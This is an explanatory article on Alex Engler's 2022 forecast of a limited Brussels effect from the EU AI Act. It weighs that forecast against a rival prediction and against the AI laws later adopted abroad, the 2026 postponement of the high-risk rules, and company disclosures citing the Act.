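# Alex Engler's 2022 forecast of a limited Brussels effect from the EU AI Act

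## What did Engler predict, and why?

In June 2022, the American researcher Alex Engler predicted that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have only some of the worldwide influence that many officials in Brussels expected. EU privacy law had already changed how companies and governments around the world treat personal data, and these officials expected the AI Act to repeat that success. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when Engler made his prediction, and the Act became law in 2024.

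Engler was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2022 and worked on the Act in Berlin and Brussels as a Fulbright-Schuman scholar, according to a biography published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He published the forecast in a report, *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*, and in a shorter article, *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*.

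The draft that Engler analysed sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or deepfake, and set no requirements for most other AI. Its main requirements were for providers of high-risk AI, who would have to manage risks, meet data standards, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of the same draft, reported an estimate that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would be high-risk. The high-risk class consisted of AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, and a list of stand-alone systems for tasks such as hiring, education and credit scoring, which Engler called AI in human services.

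When the European Commission announced its proposal for the AI Act, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". There was also an economic argument that if Europe regulated first, its companies would adapt first and have a head start once the rest of the world adopted the same rules. Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", was more measured, telling Fortune (2021) that there were "likely to be instances where this will be the global standard".

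### What counts as a Brussels effect

Engler's forecast only makes sense under his definition of the Brussels effect, which is narrower than the term's loose everyday use. Under his definition, the EU sets a rule by itself and the rule becomes a worldwide standard because companies want access to a market of 450 million consumers. In the de facto effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. Engler's example is cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. EU law requires consent for them, and many websites ask every visitor, wherever the visitor lives, because one process is simpler than two. In the de jure effect, other jurisdictions pass laws that align with an EU law. Engler tied this closely to the behaviour of companies, because a multinational that has rebuilt its processes around the EU's rules has good reason to fight conflicting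 laws elsewhere. He thought this pressure partly explained why so many countries now have data protection laws like Europe's.

Even the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law and the model case of the Brussels effect, spread only partly beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the GDPR's right to have their data erased and its right to take their data elsewhere.

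The Act applies directly to foreign firms that sell AI in the EU or whose systems' output people use there. This extraterritorial scope is separate from the Brussels effect as Engler defines it, which requires more than influence outside the EU's borders. An American firm that documents its hiring software for German clients is obeying the law that applies to those sales. The de facto effect begins when the firm does the same for clients in Texas. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, does count extraterritorial application as one of four Brussels effects.

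### The three forecasts

Engler expected the Act to have a clear effect abroad on AI in regulated products. Foreign manufacturers already have to pass EU safety checks to sell in Europe, and the Act would add AI requirements to those checks. Most of these goods are made on large production lines. Engler used the example of a conveyor belt. A second version of the product needs a second belt, with its own testing and safety procedures, so it is usually cheaper to build everything to the EU's rules. Manufacturers that do this will then want their own governments to keep domestic law consistent with those rules.

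But Engler expected foreign companies and governments to help shape these rules. American makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms and Chinese carmakers already sold in Europe and would lobby over the details. European standards bodies would work out those details in the technical standards that firms use to show compliance. These bodies have worked closely with their international counterparts for decades. Foreign governments could also exert influence, for example through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which had a working group on standards.

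These three factors affect who writes the rules more than how widely companies apply them. If American companies help draft a standard and then apply it everywhere, it has still spread from Europe. Someone who cares only about that spread could fairly read the product forecast as a prediction of a strong Brussels effect.

The conveyor-belt argument also fits some products better than others. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the draft placed no new duties directly on makers of cars and aircraft, two of Engler's examples. The Commission would only have to take the Act's requirements into account in later rules for those sectors. Mass-produced objects can also run different software in different regions. After a revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

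For AI in human services, Engler thought the Act's influence outside the EU would depend on how a company builds the system. LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, uses algorithms to place job advertisements and recommend candidates. These algorithms draw on the behaviour of users worldwide, so the company cannot easily isolate a European part, and changes made for the EU would reach nearly all users. A conflicting law in another country would seriously inconvenience LinkedIn, which might need two sets of records and two risk management processes, or even a different website for some users. Engler therefore expected LinkedIn and Microsoft to resist such laws, making the laws less likely to pass.

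By contrast, a firm that builds hiring software for individual employers makes many models, for different job openings and often for different languages and regions. Nothing obliges it to apply the Act to a model that screens applicants in Brazil. Engler expected such developers to extend only some of the Act's requirements to models used outside the EU. Automatic logging is useful anyway and costs little to extend once the code is written. Human oversight and quality management cost money for every model, and many firms would skip them where no regulator could check. Engler acknowledged that the line between platform and local software can blur. A vendor that sells employee-management software to multinational clients might comply everywhere or might charge more for use in the EU, and he did not say which was more likely.

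Engler called universal disclosure "the most likely outcome" for chatbots. Adding a line to a website saying that its chatbot is an AI takes almost no work, so Engler saw no reason for a company to build a separate chatbot for Europeans or to exclude them. Smartphone apps might be different, because many companies already produce a separate app for each country, and only the European ones would need the notice. Engler expected the overall change to be visible but relatively minor.

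### The forecast as a list of claims

Put in a form that later events can test, the forecast comes to eight claims:

1. Apart from its influence over some online platforms, the Act will "only moderately shape international regulation".
2. Many foreign manufacturers will apply the Act's rules for AI in products to goods they sell outside the EU, and will press for consistent laws at home.
3. Exporters, international standards bodies and foreign governments will help to shape the detailed rules for those products.
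4. Global platforms with high-risk AI, such as LinkedIn, will apply the Act's requirements more or less across the whole platform and oppose conflicting laws elsewhere.
5. Developers of localised software, such as hiring models built for each job, will follow the Act in the EU and only selectively elsewhere.
6. Most websites with chatbots will tell visitors everywhere that they are dealing with an AI.
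7. Apps made for particular countries may carry that notice only in Europe.
8. The Act's bans will stay mostly within the EU, and its rules for governments' own use of AI will at most inspire other countries.

Engler's predictions are hard to score because he gave no probabilities, dates or thresholds. It is unclear, for example, how many manufacturers count as "many" or how much influence is more than moderate. The missing dates matter more now that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Claim 7 is only about what may happen, and its reservation about apps is missing from the opening summary of Engler's report, where he predicts disclosure on "most websites and apps".

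In a footnote, Engler sets aside the EU's normative power, meaning its ability to change what people elsewhere regard as right, to concentrate on laws and business incentives. If a company labeled its chatbots worldwide because customers had come to expect honesty, it would therefore be hard to say whether that should count in judging his forecast.

The worst difficulty is whether laws that other countries pass because the Act inspired them count as part of the Brussels effect. Engler concedes in his conclusion that the Act may inspire such laws, perhaps for the same high-risk categories, but adds that this "would not reflect voluntary emulation, rather the more coercive side of the Brussels ...". Taken literally, that is odd, because the same report defines the Brussels effect as working "not through coercion" but through the appeal of the market. He probably meant that inspired laws are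 voluntary emulation and so fall outside the Brussels effect he was forecasting. His shorter article describes the EU's rules for government algorithms as an inspiration and a template for other countries, "if not any coercive effect". If inspired laws did count, every foreign statute modelled on the Act would be evidence against a limited effect. Excluding them leaves only laws that owe something to commercial pressure, which makes the forecast much harder to refute. The problem affects claim 1 less, because that claim is about shaping international regulation in general.

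### A rival forecast

In August 2022, two months after Engler's forecast, Siegmann (Global Priorities Institute, Oxford) and Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI) predicted a broader Brussels effect from much the same material. They judged both a de facto and a de jure effect likely for parts of the Act.

Their study adapts Bradford's work into five conditions that favour a de facto effect. First, the EU market should be large, with multinational firms serving it. Second, EU rules must be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect. Third, the EU needs the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them. Fourth, supply and demand should be inelastic, meaning that they change little when the rules raise costs or alter the product. Fifth, differentiation, or offering one version in the EU and another elsewhere, should be expensive compared with selling the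 EU version everywhere.

For a firm that stays in Europe, the decision comes down to a comparison of profits outside it. Leaving aside some smaller costs of proving compliance, the firm sells its EU-compliant product abroad if

R(eu) − V(eu) > R(alt) − V(alt) − F(alt) − D

Here R(eu) is the revenue that the compliant product earns outside the EU, and V(eu) is the extra cost of compliance on those sales. R(alt) is the revenue from a separate, non-compliant product, and V(alt) and F(alt) are the variable and fixed costs of meeting other countries' rules with it. D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of EU compliance does not appear because the firm has already paid it. D is high when compliance requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, a change near the start of development such as gathering new data and retraining a model, and low when a filter or a line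 of text is enough.

This is a more general version of Engler's conveyor belt argument, and it often leads to the same predictions. Both forecasts expected a strong effect for medical devices and a weak one where markets are local. For LinkedIn, Siegmann and Anderljung accepted Engler's reasoning about deep changes to the algorithms, but noted that a platform could still confine some measures, such as human oversight, to the EU. In their summary, they count some software for managing workers among the most likely cases, but in the detailed chapter they say they are "unsure".

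On disclosure the two forecasts part. Siegmann and Anderljung gave only a "modest chance" that companies would also label AI-generated content outside the EU, and a footnote on the transparency rules as a whole records that Engler thought the effect likelier. Both sides started from the same fact. A notice is cheap to add, so Engler expected companies to add it everywhere. It is just as cheap to show it only to visitors with European internet addresses, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to spread only if customers came to value it or to see its absence as dishonest. (Their own wording varies here as well, from a "very weak" effect to "likely for some".)

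They also defined the de jure effect more broadly. Besides lobbying by companies, they counted governments copying EU law because they think it good, promotion through international bodies, and pressure through trade terms. They required only that the EU's actions had helped to cause the foreign law, since two governments can adopt similar rules independently. They thought lobbying by companies, the mechanism Engler stressed, was weak because they knew of only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme, for which anyone had shown that it occurred. If they are right, a de jure effect in Engler's narrow sense would be rare whatever the merits of the AI Act.

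Engler and Anderljung compared their views in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Policy Debate* (2022), an online discussion the Berlin think tank hosted on 9 November. Anderljung wondered whether "we just disagree about how to summarize our views". For products, that was nearly true. Anderljung expected the requirements for medical devices to spread worldwide. Engler agreed that separate versions would be costly, but replied that American device makers and their government were already deeply involved in EU standards and had come through a much bigger revision of the EU's device rules. He said that whether the result counted as a Brussels effect was "a definitional issue".

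Engler and Anderljung also had similar views on human services. Engler again cited hiring companies that build a model for each job posting, and Anderljung's own test, whether a firm runs one system or many, leads to the same conclusion. Neither could say what would happen at Uber, because neither knew whether the company assigned rides with one global algorithm or many local ones. They disagreed most clearly that day about general-purpose AI models, those usable for many tasks, which the June forecast had not covered. Their disagreement over chatbot notices, which is explicit in the written forecasts, did not come up.

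### Advice to the EU, and later writing

Engler concluded from the forecast that the EU should legislate at the pace Europe's own needs required and listen more to other democracies, or it might find itself "alone at the finish line". The EU had good reasons to pass the Act, including fighting fraud and reducing discrimination, but setting a global standard might not be one of them. European companies would get the promised head start only if the rules changed markets elsewhere, which Engler considered "uncertain, if not unlikely". Anderljung, though readier to expect a global effect, gave much the same advice in the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate. No rival, and certainly not the United States, was about to produce a comparable law, so the EU could take its time. Anderljung also saw the prospect of global influence as a reason for care, since mistakes in the text could spread too.

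Engler did not retract the forecast in *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, an April 2023 comparison of the two governments' policies. The wording on products was, if anything, firmer. Engler wrote that rules for AI in physical goods were "very likely to see a 'Brussels Effect'", in which trading partners, including the United States, would try to influence EU standards and then adopt them. For hiring, education and finance, Engler again said the outcome depended on whether following EU rules abroad would cost companies less than offering different versions in different markets, and noted that they already tailored many of these models to particular places and languages. Engler expected American and European rules to diverge in these fields.

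## Have other countries adopted laws like the AI Act?

No large economy outside Europe has adopted a law that matches the AI Act as a whole. Vietnam and Peru have come closest. South Korea's law uses similar categories but contains no bans and only very small fines. A Brazilian bill that resembles the Act more closely than South Korea's law does has been in the lower house of Congress since December 2024. The de jure effect, in which other jurisdictions align their laws with the EU's, is therefore weak so far, and weaker still when limited to laws that resulted partly from pressure by companies.

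Other countries' laws can be compared fairly concretely with the Act on four features, which are its risk tiers, its bans, its check before sale for high-risk systems, and its fines. The fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The check is milder than it sounds because, as Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, providers usually carry it out themselves and only some systems need an outside assessor.

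| Jurisdiction | Status | Risk tiers | Bans | Checks before sale | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Law since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Required for high-risk AI, mostly by the provider itself | 7% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | One class, "high-impact" | No | No compulsory outside audit | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Required for high-risk AI | Left to government decree |
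| Brazil | Bill in the lower house | Yes | Yes | Impact assessment by the firm | R$50 million per breach |
| Canada | Bill, lapsed in January 2025 | One class, "high-impact" | No list of banned uses | Assessment by the firm | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
| Japan | Law since 2025 | No | No | No | None |
| Colorado | Passed in 2024, start postponed | One class, "high-risk" | No | Impact assessment by the firm using the system | $20,000 per violation |
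| California | In force since January 2026 | Only the most powerful models | No | No approval needed | $1 million per violation |

### South Korea

South Korea passed its Framework Act on AI in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its central category is "high-impact AI". According to the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*), a system is high-impact if it has the "potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" and is used in one of the areas that the law lists.

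Much of the Korean list is similar to the AI Act's. It includes hiring, loan assessments, the grading of school pupils, decisions about public services, energy supply and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Unlike the EU's list, it does not name border control or the courts. It does name medical devices, which the EU covers through its product safety laws. Firms also have similar duties under both laws, including managing risks, keeping documents and providing for human oversight.

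South Korea's law resembles the AI Act less closely in its enforcement. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, stressed in a 2025 survey of AI laws around the world that South Korea requires no third-party audit and no lengthy technical file. But most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI in the EU will not need an outside audit either. The larger difference is that such a provider must complete its own assessment against detailed requirements before selling the system in the EU, while South Korea mostly enforces its law after a product is on the market.

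South Korea caps its fines at 30 million won, several hundred times less than the EU's €15 million. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three grounds for them: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in the country, and defying corrective orders or refusing inspections. For a large foreign company, the science ministry's power to suspend a service that endangers safety is probably a more serious threat than the fines.

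Even these penalties are mostly on hold. The US government's International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally defer fines and investigations except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. The ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). But the ministry's own documents describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

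South Korea's law also imposes safety duties on developers of very powerful models, regardless of how the models will be used. The government identifies these models partly by the computation used to train them. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in the world met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

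### Vietnam and Latin America

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, after Bologa's survey, is the best single piece of evidence that any country has followed the EU. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, prohibits practices such as exploiting vulnerable groups, and requires a conformity assessment before high-risk systems go into use. This makes it close to the Act on three of the four features. The fourth is undecided because the law lets the government set the size of fines.

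Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, names Vietnam and Peru among "many countries" with laws based on the AI Act. Mulrenan (2026) quotes him in *Setting the standards for AI*, a survey for the International Bar Association. Rotenberg says the laws share features such as risk tiers, compulsory impact assessments, independent supervisors and bans. Peru passed a short AI law in 2023 and added detailed rules in 2025 that separate prohibited uses from high-risk ones. Bologa generally found few imitators but also singled out Peru, and reported that analysts doubted the country had the means to enforce its rules. Chile's government proposed a bill in 2024 that also follows the Act's risk tiers, with a prohibited class at the top.

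Brazil would matter much more than either. Its bill, PL 2338/2023, would ban systems of "excessive" risk, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and would place heavier duties on high-risk systems. In *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), the law firm Covington described the bill as "modeled on the EU AI Act".

Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024, but the bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable with the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, under which Ribeiro would deliver an opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia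 votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta was waiting in June for an agreement with the Senate. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, and in late August the special committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion. The bill remained in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero (2026) described its provisions in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*.

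If the Chamber approves the bill with significant changes, it must go back to the Senate. *Brazil's AI Act*, an analysis by another law firm, Barbieri Advogados, predicted a delay into 2027 if the Chamber did not act by August 2026. Brazil's senators have copied much of the EU's AI Act, but the country has not yet adopted a similar law.

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems and allowed fines similar in size to those in the EU's AI Act, but it lapsed in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. Bologa still listed it afterwards, beside Brazil's bill, as one of the two approaches closest to the EU model among major economies.

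### Countries that chose another model

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is a general AI law like the EU's, but the two have almost nothing else in common. Japan's law sets national goals and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies face no binding duties as developers, as Haggard and McKinney (2026) explain in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*. The government's main sanction is to publicly name companies that use AI to violate human rights, a power Simpson describes in the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*.

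The UK has no general AI law and asks existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors. Switzerland rejected the EU's approach and will instead make limited changes to existing laws to implement the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. China regulates AI heavily, but through separate rules for particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. It dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative agenda for 2025.

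Norway is adopting the AI Act because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose non-EU members have agreed by treaty to adopt the laws of the single market. This is not evidence of a Brussels effect, since Norway's lawmakers did not choose the Act over other models and no company had to persuade them to adopt it.

The United States has moved furthest from what the EU's more hopeful officials forecast. Congress has passed no general AI law. A December 2025 presidential order aimed to limit conflicting state rules, and a June 2026 order addressed the security of the most advanced models through voluntary cooperation with developers.

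Colorado's law of May 2024 is the US law closest to the EU's rules for AI in human services. It applies to systems that play a substantial part in decisions about areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and it requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Almada (2025) notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that US lawyers described the law as influenced by the EU. However, Colorado enacted it slightly before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. The state's legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, before any company had to comply. Colorado therefore counts as a state that passed such a law, but it doesn't show that the model has worked there.

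California and New York have passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither law classifies AI by use or regulates hiring and credit software, so neither resembles the part of the Act that Engler mainly analysed in 2022.

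### Lobbying or borrowing?

In Engler's mechanism, companies first adapt to EU rules and then lobby abroad. But South Korea passed its law in December 2024 and Vietnam a year later, both before companies had to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. Companies could have lobbied in anticipation of those rules, but they had no finished compliance systems to protect.

The evidence for borrowing is stronger. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the South Korean government said it would take account of trends in the US, the EU and Japan as it developed its rules. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the law as following "in the footsteps" of both the EU's and Colorado's. A law that draws on several models is hard to attribute to the EU's influence alone.

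Two laws can also have similar wording because they drew on the same source. South Korea's law defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability, which is very close to the EU's definition. But the EU took much of its definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes South Korea, and South Korea may have done the same. That similarity would not count as a Brussels effect even under Siegmann and Anderljung's broader definition of the term.

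The most direct evidence of how companies acted comes from Brazil, where they mostly resisted the AI bill. The newspaper Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the national confederation of industry opposed it before the Senate vote. Technology firms worked largely through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* describes how the Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, then focused the governance duties on high-risk systems and changed provisions that raised costs for business. The focus on high-risk systems brought the bill closer to the Act, which also concentrates its duties on them, but the change responded to complaints about excessive regulation rather than a mismatch with EU law.

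The dispute over copyright is more ambiguous. The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders, which the AI Act does not, and industry groups said this could make developing AI in Brazil "unfeasible". Their opposition fits Engler's forecast, but it fits equally well with companies disliking a new cost. A company asking for the EU's wording when a laxer rule was available would be better evidence, but the accounts of the Brazilian debate contain no such case.

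Lobbying may also have had effects that a count of statutes misses. If a company persuades a government to drop a bill that conflicts with the AI Act, there is no new law to compare. Engler expected LinkedIn and Microsoft to resist conflicting bills. But companies also try to stop strict AI bills that don't conflict with the Act, and we can't tell from a bill's failure which motive was decisive.

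No foreign law has been shown to result from the Brussels effect as Engler narrowly defines it. If borrowing from the Act also counts, Vietnam and Peru are clear additions and South Korea and Colorado are partial ones. Brazil and Chile would add bills, which show influence on lawmakers but impose no duties. Counting borrowing changes the result substantially, from no effect to a modest one centred in Latin America. That is still consistent with Engler's claim that the Act would "only moderately shape international regulation". The US, China, Japan and the UK have all chosen other models, and the US and China matter most because the leading AI developers are based there. Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, makes the same point in Mulrenan's survey but also argues that the EU has strong influence in Latin America.

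### Why so few have copied the Act

Bologa gives cost and complexity as the main reasons. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, which the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls a "patchwork". Even European lawyers find it hard to read, so a foreign government looking for a ready-made text may prefer something simpler. Companies also have to pay much of the cost before they can sell anything, which discourages governments that hope to build an AI industry.

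South Korea fits this explanation well. It kept the AI Act's categories, dropped the expensive parts and added support for its own AI companies. Bologa overstates the cost, however, by writing that start-ups "must pay auditors" before launch, when most can assess themselves. Vietnam is harder to explain this way, since it adopted checks before use despite having fewer resources than Japan or the UK.

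Almada and Radu start from the Act's legal form. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It therefore based the Act largely on its authority over the single market and used the methods of product safety law, which treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works reasonably well for faulty machines but is much less suited to discrimination, or to many small intrusions that become serious only in combination.

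Most national parliaments don't have the EU's limits on their powers. They can protect rights directly, so they have less reason to copy a legal form that the EU adopted partly out of necessity. Almada and Radu therefore thought that the de jure effect was less likely than the de facto one. They also feared that countries that did copy the Act would import its weak protection of rights. Brazil's Senate seems to have seen this problem, since Almada describes its bill as an attempt to strengthen the protection of rights in the European framework.

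Almada and Radu suggested in 2024 that countries without enough specialists might leave the difficult design work to the EU and adopt its text. A year later Almada argued that the same shortage could prevent countries from applying the Act's rules even if they wanted to. Peru may be an example of both, because it has adopted European categories but there are doubts about enforcement. Almada also expected some governments to avoid the EU's model to show their independence or to follow another ally.

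Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether copying is the right thing to look for. In Crum's account, regulators facing a new and uncertain technology watch one another, borrow what seems to work and keep control of their own policies. The Act is hard to copy in full because it mostly sets up procedures and leaves the substance to later standards. Crum thinks its bans, which are unusually specific, might well spread.

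The evidence on bans is mixed. Vietnam, Peru and the Brazilian bill have them, while South Korea, Japan and Colorado do not. Crum's broader account fits South Korea's mixture of European, American and domestic ideas better than the claim that Brussels exported its rules. But the account is also hard to disprove, because almost any pattern short of complete copying or complete indifference would fit it. Crum offered it before there was much legislation to examine.

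The EU also sought to influence the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate on the treaty, under draft instructions to push for a risk-based approach compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu do not count this as a Brussels effect, because the EU was negotiating with other governments rather than relying on the pull of its market. A broad reading of Engler's first claim, about shaping international regulation, could still include it.

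The strongest reason for caution about the low count is that other countries have had little time to adopt similar laws. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and Crum's examples of laws it inspired are California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law, which took effect in 2020. The equivalent period for the AI Act, adopted in 2024, runs from 2026 to 2028, and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI will not apply until near the end of that period. Bologa acknowledged that a scandal, such as a death caused by an autonomous vehicle, could lead governments to look for a ready-made law. The same could happen if a few large technology companies decided to build everything to EU specifications.

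## Have companies applied the high-risk rules outside Europe?

Companies do not yet have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules even inside the EU, so it is too early to tell whether they will follow them elsewhere. For now, we can only examine preparations for the rules, namely what companies publish about their AI policies and how the technical standards are progressing.

### The postponement

The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 (the law firm Morgan Lewis, *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026).

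In the preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies also lacked official guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published its guidelines only in May 2026, and as a draft, according to Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026) in *EU AI Act Update*.

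Engler's claims about manufacturers, platforms and localised software (claims 2, 4 and 5) therefore can't be properly tested until 2028 or later. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too soon to tell from evidence whether the Act had set a worldwide standard. The Omnibus has prolonged the wait for high-risk AI.

The Omnibus also changed which law will govern AI in some products. It removed machinery, which includes Engler's example of robotic arms from Japan, from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated text of the amendments, these must reflect the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs and monitoring after sale. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*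 (2026), an explanation by the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

Engler's conveyor-belt argument still applies after this change, because a robot maker saves the same money by building one version whichever EU law contains the rule. But the forecast becomes harder to judge. If Japanese manufacturers build all their robots to the new requirements in 2029, that will strictly be a Brussels effect of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act would still deserve some credit if the Commission carries its requirements over intact, though less clearly if the Commission weakens them.

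Of Engler's three examples of exports, only American medical devices still fall directly under the high-risk rules, which already did not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Even for medical devices, the Commission can now limit particular requirements of the Act where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classing AI in a product as high-risk. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically qualify if its failure creates no danger. Engler's forecast about products may still come true, but it now covers fewer products than it did in 2022.

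### What companies disclose

The broadest evidence on companies comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of 2,972 companies. The study used a language model to search their annual reports, policies and web pages, and recorded an answer only where the documents were explicit. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to the results.

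Only 13% of the companies said that they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cited the AI Act, far more than the 12% that cited the best-known American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Foundation also analysed where the citing companies were based. According to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article that gives the sample as 2,973, 47% of them had their headquarters outside the EU. The number of companies outside the EU that cite the Act is then

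2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or about 3% of the sample.

The first of these percentages is disputed. UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a launch notice for the study, gives the share of companies committed to a framework as one in ten, and Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* gives 10%. That would reduce the 96 companies to 74. The full study supports the higher figure. It gives separate rates for five sectors, from 34.4% in communication services to 2.9% in energy. For the total to be 10%, the other six sectors would have to average about 2%, yet the study names energy as one of the two lowest. (It also prints 28.7% in one place, but the text beside it speaks of nearly nine in ten companies without a commitment. The same number appears later as the answer to a different question, so it is probably a layout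 error.)

About 4% of the companies outside the EU cite the Act, compared with at least 16% of those inside it. Non-EU companies still make up 47% of those citing the Act because they are at least 77% of the sample. That 77% is a minimum because the study's count of 676 companies in Europe apart from the UK includes some Swiss or Norwegian ones.

Even 16% is low for companies based in the EU, many of which will have to comply whether or not they mention the Act in an annual report. Mentions are therefore a poor measure of compliance, and they could understate the Act's influence abroad as easily as overstate it.

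An American company might cite the Act only because it sells in France, so a citation does not show that a company applies the Act outside Europe. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a foreign headquarters does not establish that, because the Act can apply to companies based outside the EU, as its text shows (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Foundation and UNESCO make the same point in their study. Some of the 96 companies may have no business in the EU and have chosen the Act as a model. They would be much better evidence of its appeal, but the published figures do not separate them from the rest.

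The Foundation interprets the data as showing a Brussels effect that is not yet broad but is "visible, significant, and concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest". Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of the citing companies outside the EU, and communication and financial services firms another 29%. American companies are the largest national group, at 35%, or about 34 firms. Companies in non-EU European countries such as the UK, Switzerland and Norway make up about 24%.

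An early Brussels effect could well produce this pattern, but so could the Act's extraterritorial scope, because the companies with the strongest incentive to please European regulators are mostly those that already sell in Europe. The Norwegian companies will come under the Act anyway, since Norway is adopting it.

The study does contain some evidence about what companies do, not just which laws they name. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy of human oversight for AI, one of the Act's central requirements for high-risk systems. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Companies may do more than their public documents show, but these figures give little reason to think that many have already adopted the Act's requirements in full.

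Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. Company size, rather than the Act, could explain much of this difference. An American company that discusses a European law in its public reports is probably big enough to have a large legal department, and the study found that the largest companies were nearly twice as likely as small ones to have an AI strategy.

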